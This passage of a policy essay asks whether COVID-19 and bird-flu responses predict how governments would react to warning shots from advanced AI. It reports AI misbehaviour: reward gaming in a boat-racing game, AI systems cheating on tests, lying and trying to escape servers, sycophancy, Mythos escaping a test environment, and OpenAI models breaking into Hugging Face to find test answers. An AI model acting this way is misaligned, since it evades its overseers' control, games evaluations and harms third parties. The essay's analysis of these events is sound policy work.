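Officials rehearsed parts of the new arrangements in September and October 2025 in Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest pandemic exercise to date. The government published a new pandemic strategy on the same day as its reply and promised a report on the exercise for winter 2026. These changes should save some of the time that ministers lost in February 2020 working out who was in charge. They seem less likely to prevent another delay like the one in autumn 2020, because the reply's plans for decision-making set no level of infections or hospital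 admissions at which ministers would have to act.

### Bird flu as an early test

H5N1 bird flu has already tested how the US government responds to an early warning. In the early 2000s about 60% of people known to have caught the virus died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), although most recent American cases have been mild. In March 2024 officials found the virus in dairy cattle, where it had been spreading unnoticed for months. In April they ordered farmers to test milking cows before moving them between states. A national programme to test milk began only in December, more than eight months after the discovery. The government had some bird flu vaccine in its stockpile but did not offer it to farm workers, whereas Finland offered vaccine to people at high risk.

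By December 2025 there had been 41 confirmed human cases linked to commercial dairy herds, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The CDC had ended its emergency response that July, after human cases became rare. The virus still does not spread easily between people, but the strain shows signs of adapting to spread between mammals.

Hong Kong reacted much more forcefully in 1997, when H5N1 first passed directly from birds to people, infecting 18 and killing six. The government slaughtered every chicken in the territory's farms and markets before the virus had begun to spread among people, and the outbreak stopped. This was easier than anything available to the Americans in 2024, who were dealing with cows, which are worth far more than chickens and usually recover. Hong Kong also had a single government in control of the whole area, while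 US federal officials shared authority with the states.

The slow American response has done little harm so far, but that does not prove it was right, just as the absence of a pandemic in 1976 does not prove Ford was wrong. Testing milk cost little compared with the expected loss from even a small chance of a pandemic, so under the cost-loss rule officials should have started testing much sooner.

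### Rules on research that makes viruses more dangerous

Apart from the slaughter in Hong Kong, the measures described so far are mainly meant to improve the response once a dangerous virus is spreading. The main American attempt at prevention concerns experiments that could make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. People usually call these gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

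Two bird flu projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the subject controversial in 2011. In October 2014, after unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for some research of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The NIH sent letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review, in which officials at the Department of Health and Human Services weighed the risks and benefits of a proposal before funding it.

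Few proposals reached the review. Agencies had to refer a project only if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or involve a high-risk pathogen. In January 2023, the GAO found that this wording was open to inconsistent interpretations, according to *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The government's biosecurity advisers said that the NIH referred few projects, according to U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group. No other department had set up such a review.

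COVID-19 made the issue more urgent because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Others think it passed naturally from animals to people, and nobody has settled the question. Yet the US government issued no new policy on this research for more than four years. In 2022, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, cited the inaction as a reason to expect little from warning shots about AI.

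The Biden administration published tighter rules for risky pathogen studies in May 2024, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace them within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The NIH stopped accepting new proposals for "dangerous" gain-of-function research two days after the order and soon suspended existing projects. The White House missed the 120-day deadline, Reason (2025) reported. It released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

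The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as a more transmissible pathogen. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance by mid-November, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review body are in place.

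The ban applies only to federal money. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens is in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work they do with other funds, but officials acknowledge that stopping private research altogether would require further legislation.

The policy could also slow the reaction to an outbreak. Officials may ask for a faster review in a declared emergency, but even the faster review can take up to 30 days. An epidemic doubling every three days would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Most emergency research would presumably not need this review, and officials could finish it sooner. But the policy requires them to move faster only for urgent matters of national security.

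### The argument over a ban

Supporters of restriction argue that an accident in one laboratory could kill people all over the world who never agreed to the risk. They add that safer research, such as work on universal vaccines and faster manufacturing, could bring many of the same benefits. A review of the 2024 rules described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the earlier restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presents the new policy as the first explicit prohibition. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, also welcomes the separate review of borderline cases, since no list could cover every possible danger.

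Many virologists reply that viruses mutate whether or not anybody studies them, and that the research provides warning time. If scientists know in advance which changes are dangerous, they can look for them in bird flu samples and begin preparing vaccines.

Virologists also object to how much the ban covers. ASM (2026) argues that the definitions are broad and ambiguous and the penalties severe, so researchers may avoid useful work that the government never meant to stop. The suspensions of 2025 support this concern. ASM and 39 other organisations protested that the suspensions had halted research essential to public health (ASM, 2025). About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

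*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

The cost-loss rule shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose that a ban costs $1 billion a year in lost benefits and that another pandemic would cost $10 trillion, like COVID-19. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than

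$1 billion ÷ $10,000 billion = 0.01%

or 1 in 10,000. That is a low bar, but it rises with the value of the research. If a natural pandemic of that size comes once in 50 years, the average loss is $200 billion a year. Research that reduced this loss by 5% would be worth $10 billion a year, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000.

Neither number is known. The GAO interviewed eight experts, and they split evenly on whether this research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications it reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one of the experts was convinced that COVID-19 had. No one keeps a central record of all laboratory accidents, so the absence of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance. A narrow ban on the few experiments that could produce a pandemic virus seems justified, because the possible loss is so large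 and the benefits are so uncertain. The case for a ban broad enough to halt work on tuberculosis is much weaker.

Other preventive measures are also recent. In August 2026 the NIH proposed extending its nearly 50-year-old laboratory safety rules to all biological hazards, and it took comments until October (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The government has also introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security News Wire lists as a measure against bioterrorism. The pandemic led to some preventive measures in the United States, but many of them came more than five years later and are not yet fully in force.

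### Did attention fade?

A common explanation for slow reform is that the public loses interest before governments have built anything lasting. Taiwan and South Korea fit this explanation because they changed their laws while people still cared. Taiwan rewrote its disease control law in January 2004, about six months after its SARS outbreak ended. South Korea's parliament began amending its law in mid-2015, while hospitals were still treating MERS patients. The governments' new powers did not need fresh public alarm to remain in place until 2020. Britain, by contrast, responded to its COVID-19 inquiry's findings on decision-making six years after its first lockdown.

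New institutions can, however, decay or fail when they are needed. Canada founded a national public health agency after SARS, but its network for spotting foreign outbreaks had stopped issuing alerts by mid-2019. South Korea created its own disease control agency in 2004 but still handled MERS badly in 2015. Officials then fixed specific faults that the outbreak had exposed, such as slow testing, and kept practising. In December 2019 the agency rehearsed its response to an unknown pneumonia arriving from China.

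The people behind the American reversals remembered the pandemic well, so fading attention doesn't explain their decisions. Trump left the WHO partly because of its record on COVID-19, and the campaign against mRNA grew out of disputes over the COVID-19 vaccines. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher quoted by KBIA, says that poorer countries negotiating the treaty have "very bitter memories" of the pandemic, which make them less willing to compromise.

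Disagreement about the lesson seems a better explanation for the reversals and the stalled treaty. In 2015, few South Koreans denied that their government had tested too slowly for MERS and had been wrong to keep the names of affected hospitals secret. After COVID-19, people disagreed about lockdowns, vaccines, the WHO and the origin of the virus, so each new government could undo the changes the last one had made in response. A larger disaster can produce less agreement than a smaller one, and the scale of COVID-19 may have had this effect. The far smaller MERS outbreak did not force South Korea's government to close much of the economy, so people had less to disagree about.

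Taiwan and South Korea also focused on reacting to outbreaks, understandably, since both viruses came from abroad. A country gets most of the benefit of improving its own testing, but when it prevents an outbreak, the whole world benefits at that country's expense. China, where SARS began, banned the sale of many wild animals in 2003 and lifted much of the ban within months. In February 2020 it introduced a broader ban on trading and eating wild land animals, with exceptions for fur and traditional medicine.

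## Whether the lesson of COVID-19 carries over to AI takeoff

People who study the risks of AI have drawn opposite lessons from the pandemic. Martin thinks a little warning could rescue institutions that have wasted every earlier chance to prepare. Others expect governments to respond to a warning about AI as they did to warnings about viruses, and some critics think alarm about AI would do more harm than AI itself.

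In Martin's scenario for AI, people ignore the warning signs until attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict AI, perhaps just in time. Public attitudes shifted in roughly this way in September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the warning contained nothing new.

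*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* also gives reasons for hope that don't depend on COVID-19. One comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that even a selfish country should pay a great deal to avoid extinction. Suppose that each of 300 million Americans values their own life at $10 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth

300 million × $10 million × 0.01 = $30 trillion

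to them, or roughly a year of the country's output. A government would have to be very irrational to ignore a benefit of that size. But the calculation shows only how much people should want to act once they believe in the danger, and disbelief caused much of the delay in earlier disasters.

Martin also mentions the many times somebody stopped a nuclear war at the last moment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people lucky enough to survive can count near misses. The researcher Anders Sandberg replies that if survival had been mostly luck, survivors should remember few near misses from the years with the most warheads, but they remember many.

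Martin suspects that the reaction may be weaker for AI because people have a historical memory of plague and a natural disgust at infection, and neither helps them fear a computer program. In 2020 they could also check the death count every evening.

### Krakovna's pessimism and Shah's reply

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna interpreted the same months much more pessimistically. Her essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) uses fellow researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would mean four years of growth at about 19% a year, several times today's rate, before the most extreme changes.

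A slow AI takeoff should give institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered all three advantages and that most institutions wasted them. The lessons governments had learned from SARS did not prepare them for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did not. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Those who wanted to act early appeared to be panicking, while those who dismissed the danger appeared prudent. Krakovna expects the same with AI, and concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

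In a later note she added some counterevidence. Governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may get better with practice, at least at handling dangers that resemble earlier ones.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI should be an easier test than COVID-19. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a takeoff that lasts years. An epidemic that doubles every three days doubles 20 times in two months. If the most dangerous AI capability doubled every six months (an invented figure), 20 doublings would take ten years.

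Shah also expected the underlying problems to be visible in weaker systems. The pandemic raised questions that no recent epidemic had raised, such as what a lockdown of a whole American state should cover. In contrast, the reasons why an AI system pursues the wrong goal should stay much the same as systems become more powerful. Finally, people can prevent the problem altogether, because a company can decide not to release an AI system it doesn't trust, whereas nobody decides whether a new virus will appear. (People who suspect a laboratory accident in Wuhan would dispute that contrast.)

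When a critic pointed out that governments had failed in 2020 even at tasks they understood well, Shah agreed that this undercut his argument about new problems, though not his other two arguments. He thought it quite likely that institutions had failed on a massive scale. He also accepted that AI might never produce the sort of crisis that makes officials decide quickly, and said he would be pessimistic if safety depended on noticing failures in powerful systems and then mobilising. Even so, he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%, because people could still agree not to build powerful AI if nobody could find a way to make it safe.

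How much people can learn about powerful AI from weaker systems depends on how they describe the weaker systems' failures. In one case that Shah discusses, developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score, and it went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. People learn almost nothing about powerful AI if they conclude only that this game needs a better scoring rule. The more general conclusion is that AI systems pursue what their developers measure instead of what the developers want. Recognizing this central difficulty is only a first step in alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

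Later experience supports Shah more on whether people will notice the problems than on whether they will fix them. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI systems that cheated on coding problems, lied, and tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot yet learn from such failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering exactly what went wrong. AI systems were still flattering users excessively in August 2025, months after the press had connected such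 flattery with cases of psychosis and suicide.

### Soares's argument from virus research

In 2022 Soares argued that governments had already taken an easier version of the test and failed it. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot that cost trillions of dollars and killed millions of people.
2. Governments did not respond by restricting research that makes viruses more dangerous.
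3. Restricting AI is much harder. Only a small number of scientists want to do the virus research, often with public money, while AI companies expect enormous profits and the case for fearing AI is more abstract.
4. Institutions that fail at an easy task after a severe warning will not succeed at a harder task of the same kind.

People should not rely on a warning shot to make governments act sensibly on AI. Soares allowed that someone might still be hopeful because they thought government help was unnecessary. But he said anyone who expected governments to start acting sensibly had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

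The second premise is no longer quite true, since the United States suspended some of this research in 2025 and banned federal funding for the most dangerous kinds in July 2026. This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because the first restrictions came more than five years after the pandemic began and they cover only one country's public money. In autumn 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is even roughly right, a response that takes five years would come too late to help.

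The fourth premise is weaker. Readers of Soares's essay objected that governments are large and uneven, and can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. The more uneven they are, the less one failure should count. Suppose that before 2020 there was a 50% chance that governments would respond well to a warning shot from AI. If governments capable of that would have restricted virus research 90% of the time, and less capable ones 10% of the time, the failure to restrict it lowers the chance to 10%. If the capable ones would have restricted it only half the time, the chance falls to about 36%. Soares's evidence should therefore considerably reduce hope of a good response to AI, but not eliminate it.

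The readers also looked for harder problems that governments had managed, and suggested the year 2000 computer repairs, the ban on CFCs, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Most of these involved things that few people badly wanted to keep, or that had good substitutes. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, because many governments had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and could pressure the allies they protected, whereas with AI the most powerful countries would have to restrain themselves.

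Another objection is that warning shots don't have to work through governments. An alarming incident could persuade more researchers to work on alignment, or help employees get their company to adopt a particular safeguard. This seems right, and such changes could happen within weeks, since they need no new law. However, an incident is likely to help most with safeguards that cost a company little. An employee who wants to delay a profitable product needs much more than a frightening example, particularly if a competitor will release a similar product.

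### Whether anything will count as an alarm

The threshold claim assumes that people will recognise when a danger is close. Yudkowsky had denied this for AI three years before the pandemic, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time, and five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign of safety. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire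 than an alarm is, but Yudkowsky thinks an alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that they can leave without looking foolish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people can always dispute what a new achievement means. Even leading experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Forecasts about AI also change with the wording of the question. In one survey, AI researchers asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 121 years. Those asked about every task instead gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

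Yudkowsky adds what he calls the law of continued failure, by which a country incompetent enough to protect everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number won't fix the system even after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. He writes that there is "no threshold crossed" that makes people suddenly start doing things right, which is almost the opposite of the threshold claim.

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research group AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm. She describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the person surrounded by calm actors still stayed put. She suspects that when people do leave a building, they often leave because somebody in authority requires it or because the noise is unbearable. Concern about the ozone layer, climate change and early genetic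 engineering did not start with a single alarm either. A few people risked looking silly, evidence accumulated and others gradually joined them.

COVID-19 supports Grace more than Yudkowsky on this point. Governments across Europe closed schools and shops in March 2020 while people were still arguing about the virus. But the law of continued failure describes Britain's autumn of 2020 fairly well. Distinguishing simple actions from complicated ones reconciles the two cases. A government that has planned badly can still order everyone to stay at home, which takes little skill, but it can't suddenly run a good contact-tracing system.

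Opinion about AI has also moved more than Yudkowsky's essay would suggest. He expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before AGI arrived. The economist Kaushik Basu notes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. That fits Grace's picture of gradually rising concern, but it also fits Yudkowsky's if AGI is now very close.

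Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides how much smoke should set off an alarm before there is any danger or any reason to feel embarrassed. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing now which test results would trigger inspections or a halt, much as donors agree in advance which drought forecast will release money. Officials could then follow a rule instead of admitting fear. They would still need the courage to keep to the rule when companies argued that the test was flawed.

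### Halting AI and solving alignment

Even if an alarm worked, it would help some responses much more than others. The invented figures below, in months, compare a law that halts the development of more powerful AI with a research programme that solves alignment.

| Stage | Halting development | Solving alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and believing | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding | 2 | 2 |
| Mobilising | 4 | 6 |
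| Taking effect | 1 | 60 |
| Total response time | 10 | 71 |

With a year of warning, the halt succeeds with two months to spare, while the research finishes almost five years too late. Alarm would not change these outcomes much. If it halved the time spent on believing and deciding, both responses would be two and a half months shorter, which is a quarter of the total for the halt but less than 4% for the research. Money could shorten the research somewhat, and so might AI, though people would then be relying on systems they didn't yet know how to trust. But some of the work has to happen in sequence, and nobody knows whether the estimate of five years is close to right.

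A halt to AI development can delay the danger from powerful AI while researchers look for a way to make it safe, much as lockdowns slowed COVID-19 while researchers developed vaccines. The halt doesn't itself make AI safe, so the outcome depends on how long it lasts.

One reader of Martin's essay thinks it would not last long. Governments would probably limit the computing power that developers may use for training, since large computing centres are easier to find than ideas. Meanwhile researchers would keep finding better algorithms, which produce the same capability from less computing power, and the ban would make such discoveries more valuable. Suppose that a dangerous system needs G times as much computing power as the law allows, and that better algorithms divide this requirement by r every year. The ban then lasts for

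log G ÷ log r

years. If r is 3, a ban that comes while developers are still a factor of 100 short lasts about 4.2 years. A ban that comes when they are only a factor of 10 short lasts 2.1 years.

In the example, a halt that took effect in month 10 and lasted 4.2 years would fail around month 60, about 11 months before the researchers finished. If the researchers had started a year earlier, without waiting for the alarm, they would have finished just in time. If governments had instead acted while developers were a factor of 1,000 short, the halt would have lasted 6.3 years, which is also long enough. So a halt's success looks all-or-nothing when judged by whether it starts in time, but each month earlier that it starts still gives researchers more time.

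The reader was too pessimistic in concluding that a late reaction would be useless or even harmful. The reader expected it to come when AI was within a factor of 10 or 100 of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A law could also restrict research on algorithms. If this slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a ban starting at a factor of 10 would last 5.7 years, and one starting at a factor of 100 would last 11.4 years. Governments could tighten the limit on computing power as well. But both measures would be harder to enforce than the original ban, and officials would have to keep them up for years after the first fright had passed. Martin himself expects the late strong reaction to fade when no threat seems imminent.

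### Who gains from carrying on

People who stayed at home in March 2020 were protecting themselves, whereas an AI company that stops gives up its profits while its competitors carry on. Suppose each company that continues earns $100 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. Its decision costs the world $1 trillion on average. If its owners would bear a thousandth of that loss, their share is only $1 billion, far less than the $100 billion the company earns, so they continue. In the worst case the owners would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but each can argue that somebody else will build the system anyway.

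Basu describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Companies could escape it by agreeing to slow down together, but countries face the same problem, since China could move ahead if the United States held back. Basu thinks that even if negotiations fail, the United States has no reason to go at full speed. MacAskill's calculation supports this if American restraint would lower the risk even when others continue.

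Uneven caution is also more dangerous with AI than it was with the virus. The critic who debated Shah expected several companies to have similar technology a couple of years before the decisive moment, some as careful as New Zealand was in the pandemic and others much less so. New Zealand's caution protected its people whatever other countries did, but a careful AI company can't protect anyone, including its employees, from a system that a careless one releases.

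Political division could slow a response further. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that COVID-19 may even have made virus research harder to regulate by turning a technical question into a partisan one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different information that they may no longer hear the same warning. One reader of Krakovna's essay expected dangerous AI systems to find human allies who would help block a response. This could happen without any system scheming, since people who profit from a product or depend on it will usually defend it.

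Still, companies, voters and politicians can quickly change their minds about what is in their interest. In early March 2020, European governments thought full lockdowns were infeasible, but they imposed them later that month. The obstacles to restricting AI mostly lengthen the stages of believing and deciding, which are the stages that fear shortens most.

### What a warning shot would have to do

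*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that an actual incident would help, because governments are bad at regulating dangers that exist only in forecasts. An incident lets them respond to something that has already gone wrong. They might then consider rules that had seemed politically impossible.

In 2026, several advocates of halting the development of more powerful AI tried to work out which incidents could have this effect. They proposed that a successful warning shot must be likely to happen and come early enough to be useful. It must also be sudden and surprising, and people must feel its effects. People must then blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Finally, somebody must have a workable policy ready. The table shows how two much-discussed possibilities fare on every condition except the last, which the advocates did not assess.

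| Condition | Pandemic that somebody starts with help from AI | AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Plausible, though AI also helps defenders |
| Early enough | Doubtful, since governments may be too busy with the disease | Probably |
| People feel it | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may grow worse gradually |
| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful, since experts have predicted it for years |
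| People blame AI | Doubtful, since the origin may never be clear | Probably |
| People turn against AI development | Doubtful, since AI would help to find treatments | Doubtful, since AI would help to defend networks |

Past cyberattacks illustrate how much the response to an attack depends on the disruption people feel. In 2015 an attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

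The advocates conclude that warning shots may well never lead to an adequate response. If an incident had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions in the table, it would meet all of them only 8% of the time. But there may be many incidents, and with ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 58%. The true figure could be lower, because people get used to repeated incidents, or higher, because an incident that meets only some of the conditions may still change some minds. The advocates acknowledge that many small steps might have the same effect as one great shock, but wonder whether there is time for them.

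The conditions about blame and backlash seem the most important. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning shot will come from a much weaker system. They add that people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Early deaths in an epidemic are a fair guide to later ones, because a tenth of the infections cause roughly a tenth of the deaths. The harm from AI may not grow in proportion to the danger in this way, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

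A near miss is even easier to explain away. In the comment reproduced in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern writes that a sceptic can call it an "easily patched minor bug".

Preparation can influence which lesson people draw from a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show that people with a plan ready have an advantage in a crisis. *The AI Safety community* (2026) likewise recommends drafting policies and building coalitions beforehand. It adds that governments will receive some warnings in time only if they have already set up testing, incident reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers. Such preparation makes a late reaction more likely to succeed, but the reaction then depends on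 people who acted early.

### Those who think there is plenty of time, or fear the alarm more

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent beings. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformation to take decades and considers the world on track to handle catastrophic risks, though work remains. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from whatever goes wrong. They warn, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

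AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Recent progress favours this reply on capabilities. Common Dreams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's chatbot Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to change how they work. For warning time, the important disagreement is whether the worst dangers could arrive before those changes. AI can't cause unemployment by replacing workers until employers adopt it, but a system that escaped its developer's control could be dangerous before ordinary businesses had adopted it.

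Other critics see COVID-19 as an example of excessive alarm. Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (2026), argues that governments reacted to uncertain models with extreme measures, treated dissent as immoral and rarely admitted mistakes. He fears they would do the same with AI, because officials who believe that everyone's survival is at stake stop weighing the downsides of their measures. This is a weakness of the cost-loss rule. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any precaution, so the rule does little to help officials tell good precautions from bad ones. They would also need to ask whether a measure would lower the risk and whether they could reverse it.

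*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. For example, it cites a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and says COVID-19 killed 7 million. But that is only the official count. Estimates of excess deaths are roughly two to five times as high, so the prediction was close to the truth. The argument also confuses warnings with predictions, as Schubert described.

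The political writer Michael Lind (2026) raises a more practical objection in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, that rushed regulation is bad regulation. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers. He sees AI as a set of tools with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, rather than a single thing to regulate. His approach works well for a faulty medical device, since a court can compensate the victims and make the maker more careful next time. But a court can act only after the harm has happened, so the approach works badly for harm that nobody could reverse.

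However, Lind is right about haste, and the late strong reaction is hasty by definition. A government that waits for panic will write its law in a few weeks, with whatever advice is available. It could instead draft the law now, let companies and critics challenge it, and leave it unused unless the agreed signs appear. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the government will have wasted some drafting work.

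## AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 and what governments did about them

The United States had no such law in November 2025, when the first in a series of serious AI incidents became public. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had cancelled a 2023 order requiring the leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The European Union already had a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies that sign it must assess severe risks and report incidents, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). But most of the leading companies are American, so the US response matters most.

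### Warnings before July 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its AI system, Claude, to break into organisations' computers. The company believes the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

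The reaction was brief. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on AI policy, describes front-page coverage but little urgency a month later. The largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

Later attacks were worse but got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. In an attack on a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the control systems as a target without being asked, according to the security company Dragos. The attackers did not reach those systems.

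In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The company also disclosed that Mythos had escaped a closed test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. Hardly anyone reacted to the escape, which Anthropic had described deep inside a 244-page document.

Officials reacted to what Mythos could do. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that large companies with early access warned that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. On 2 June, one to two months after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed agencies to strengthen their own computer security and gave national security officials 60 days to work out how to test the most capable models. Companies could choose to let the government examine a model for 30 days before release.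 The 60 days ended on 1 August with no public sign of a testing system, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

On 12 June, ten days after the government signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos or to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls around the end of June, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to show the government future models before release.

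This was the fastest official action in the period, and it shows that a government can halt the use of an AI system within hours if one company controls access to it. But the reason for acting was weak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives said in a signed letter that the threat was overstated.

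### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. They accessed a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face detected and stopped them.

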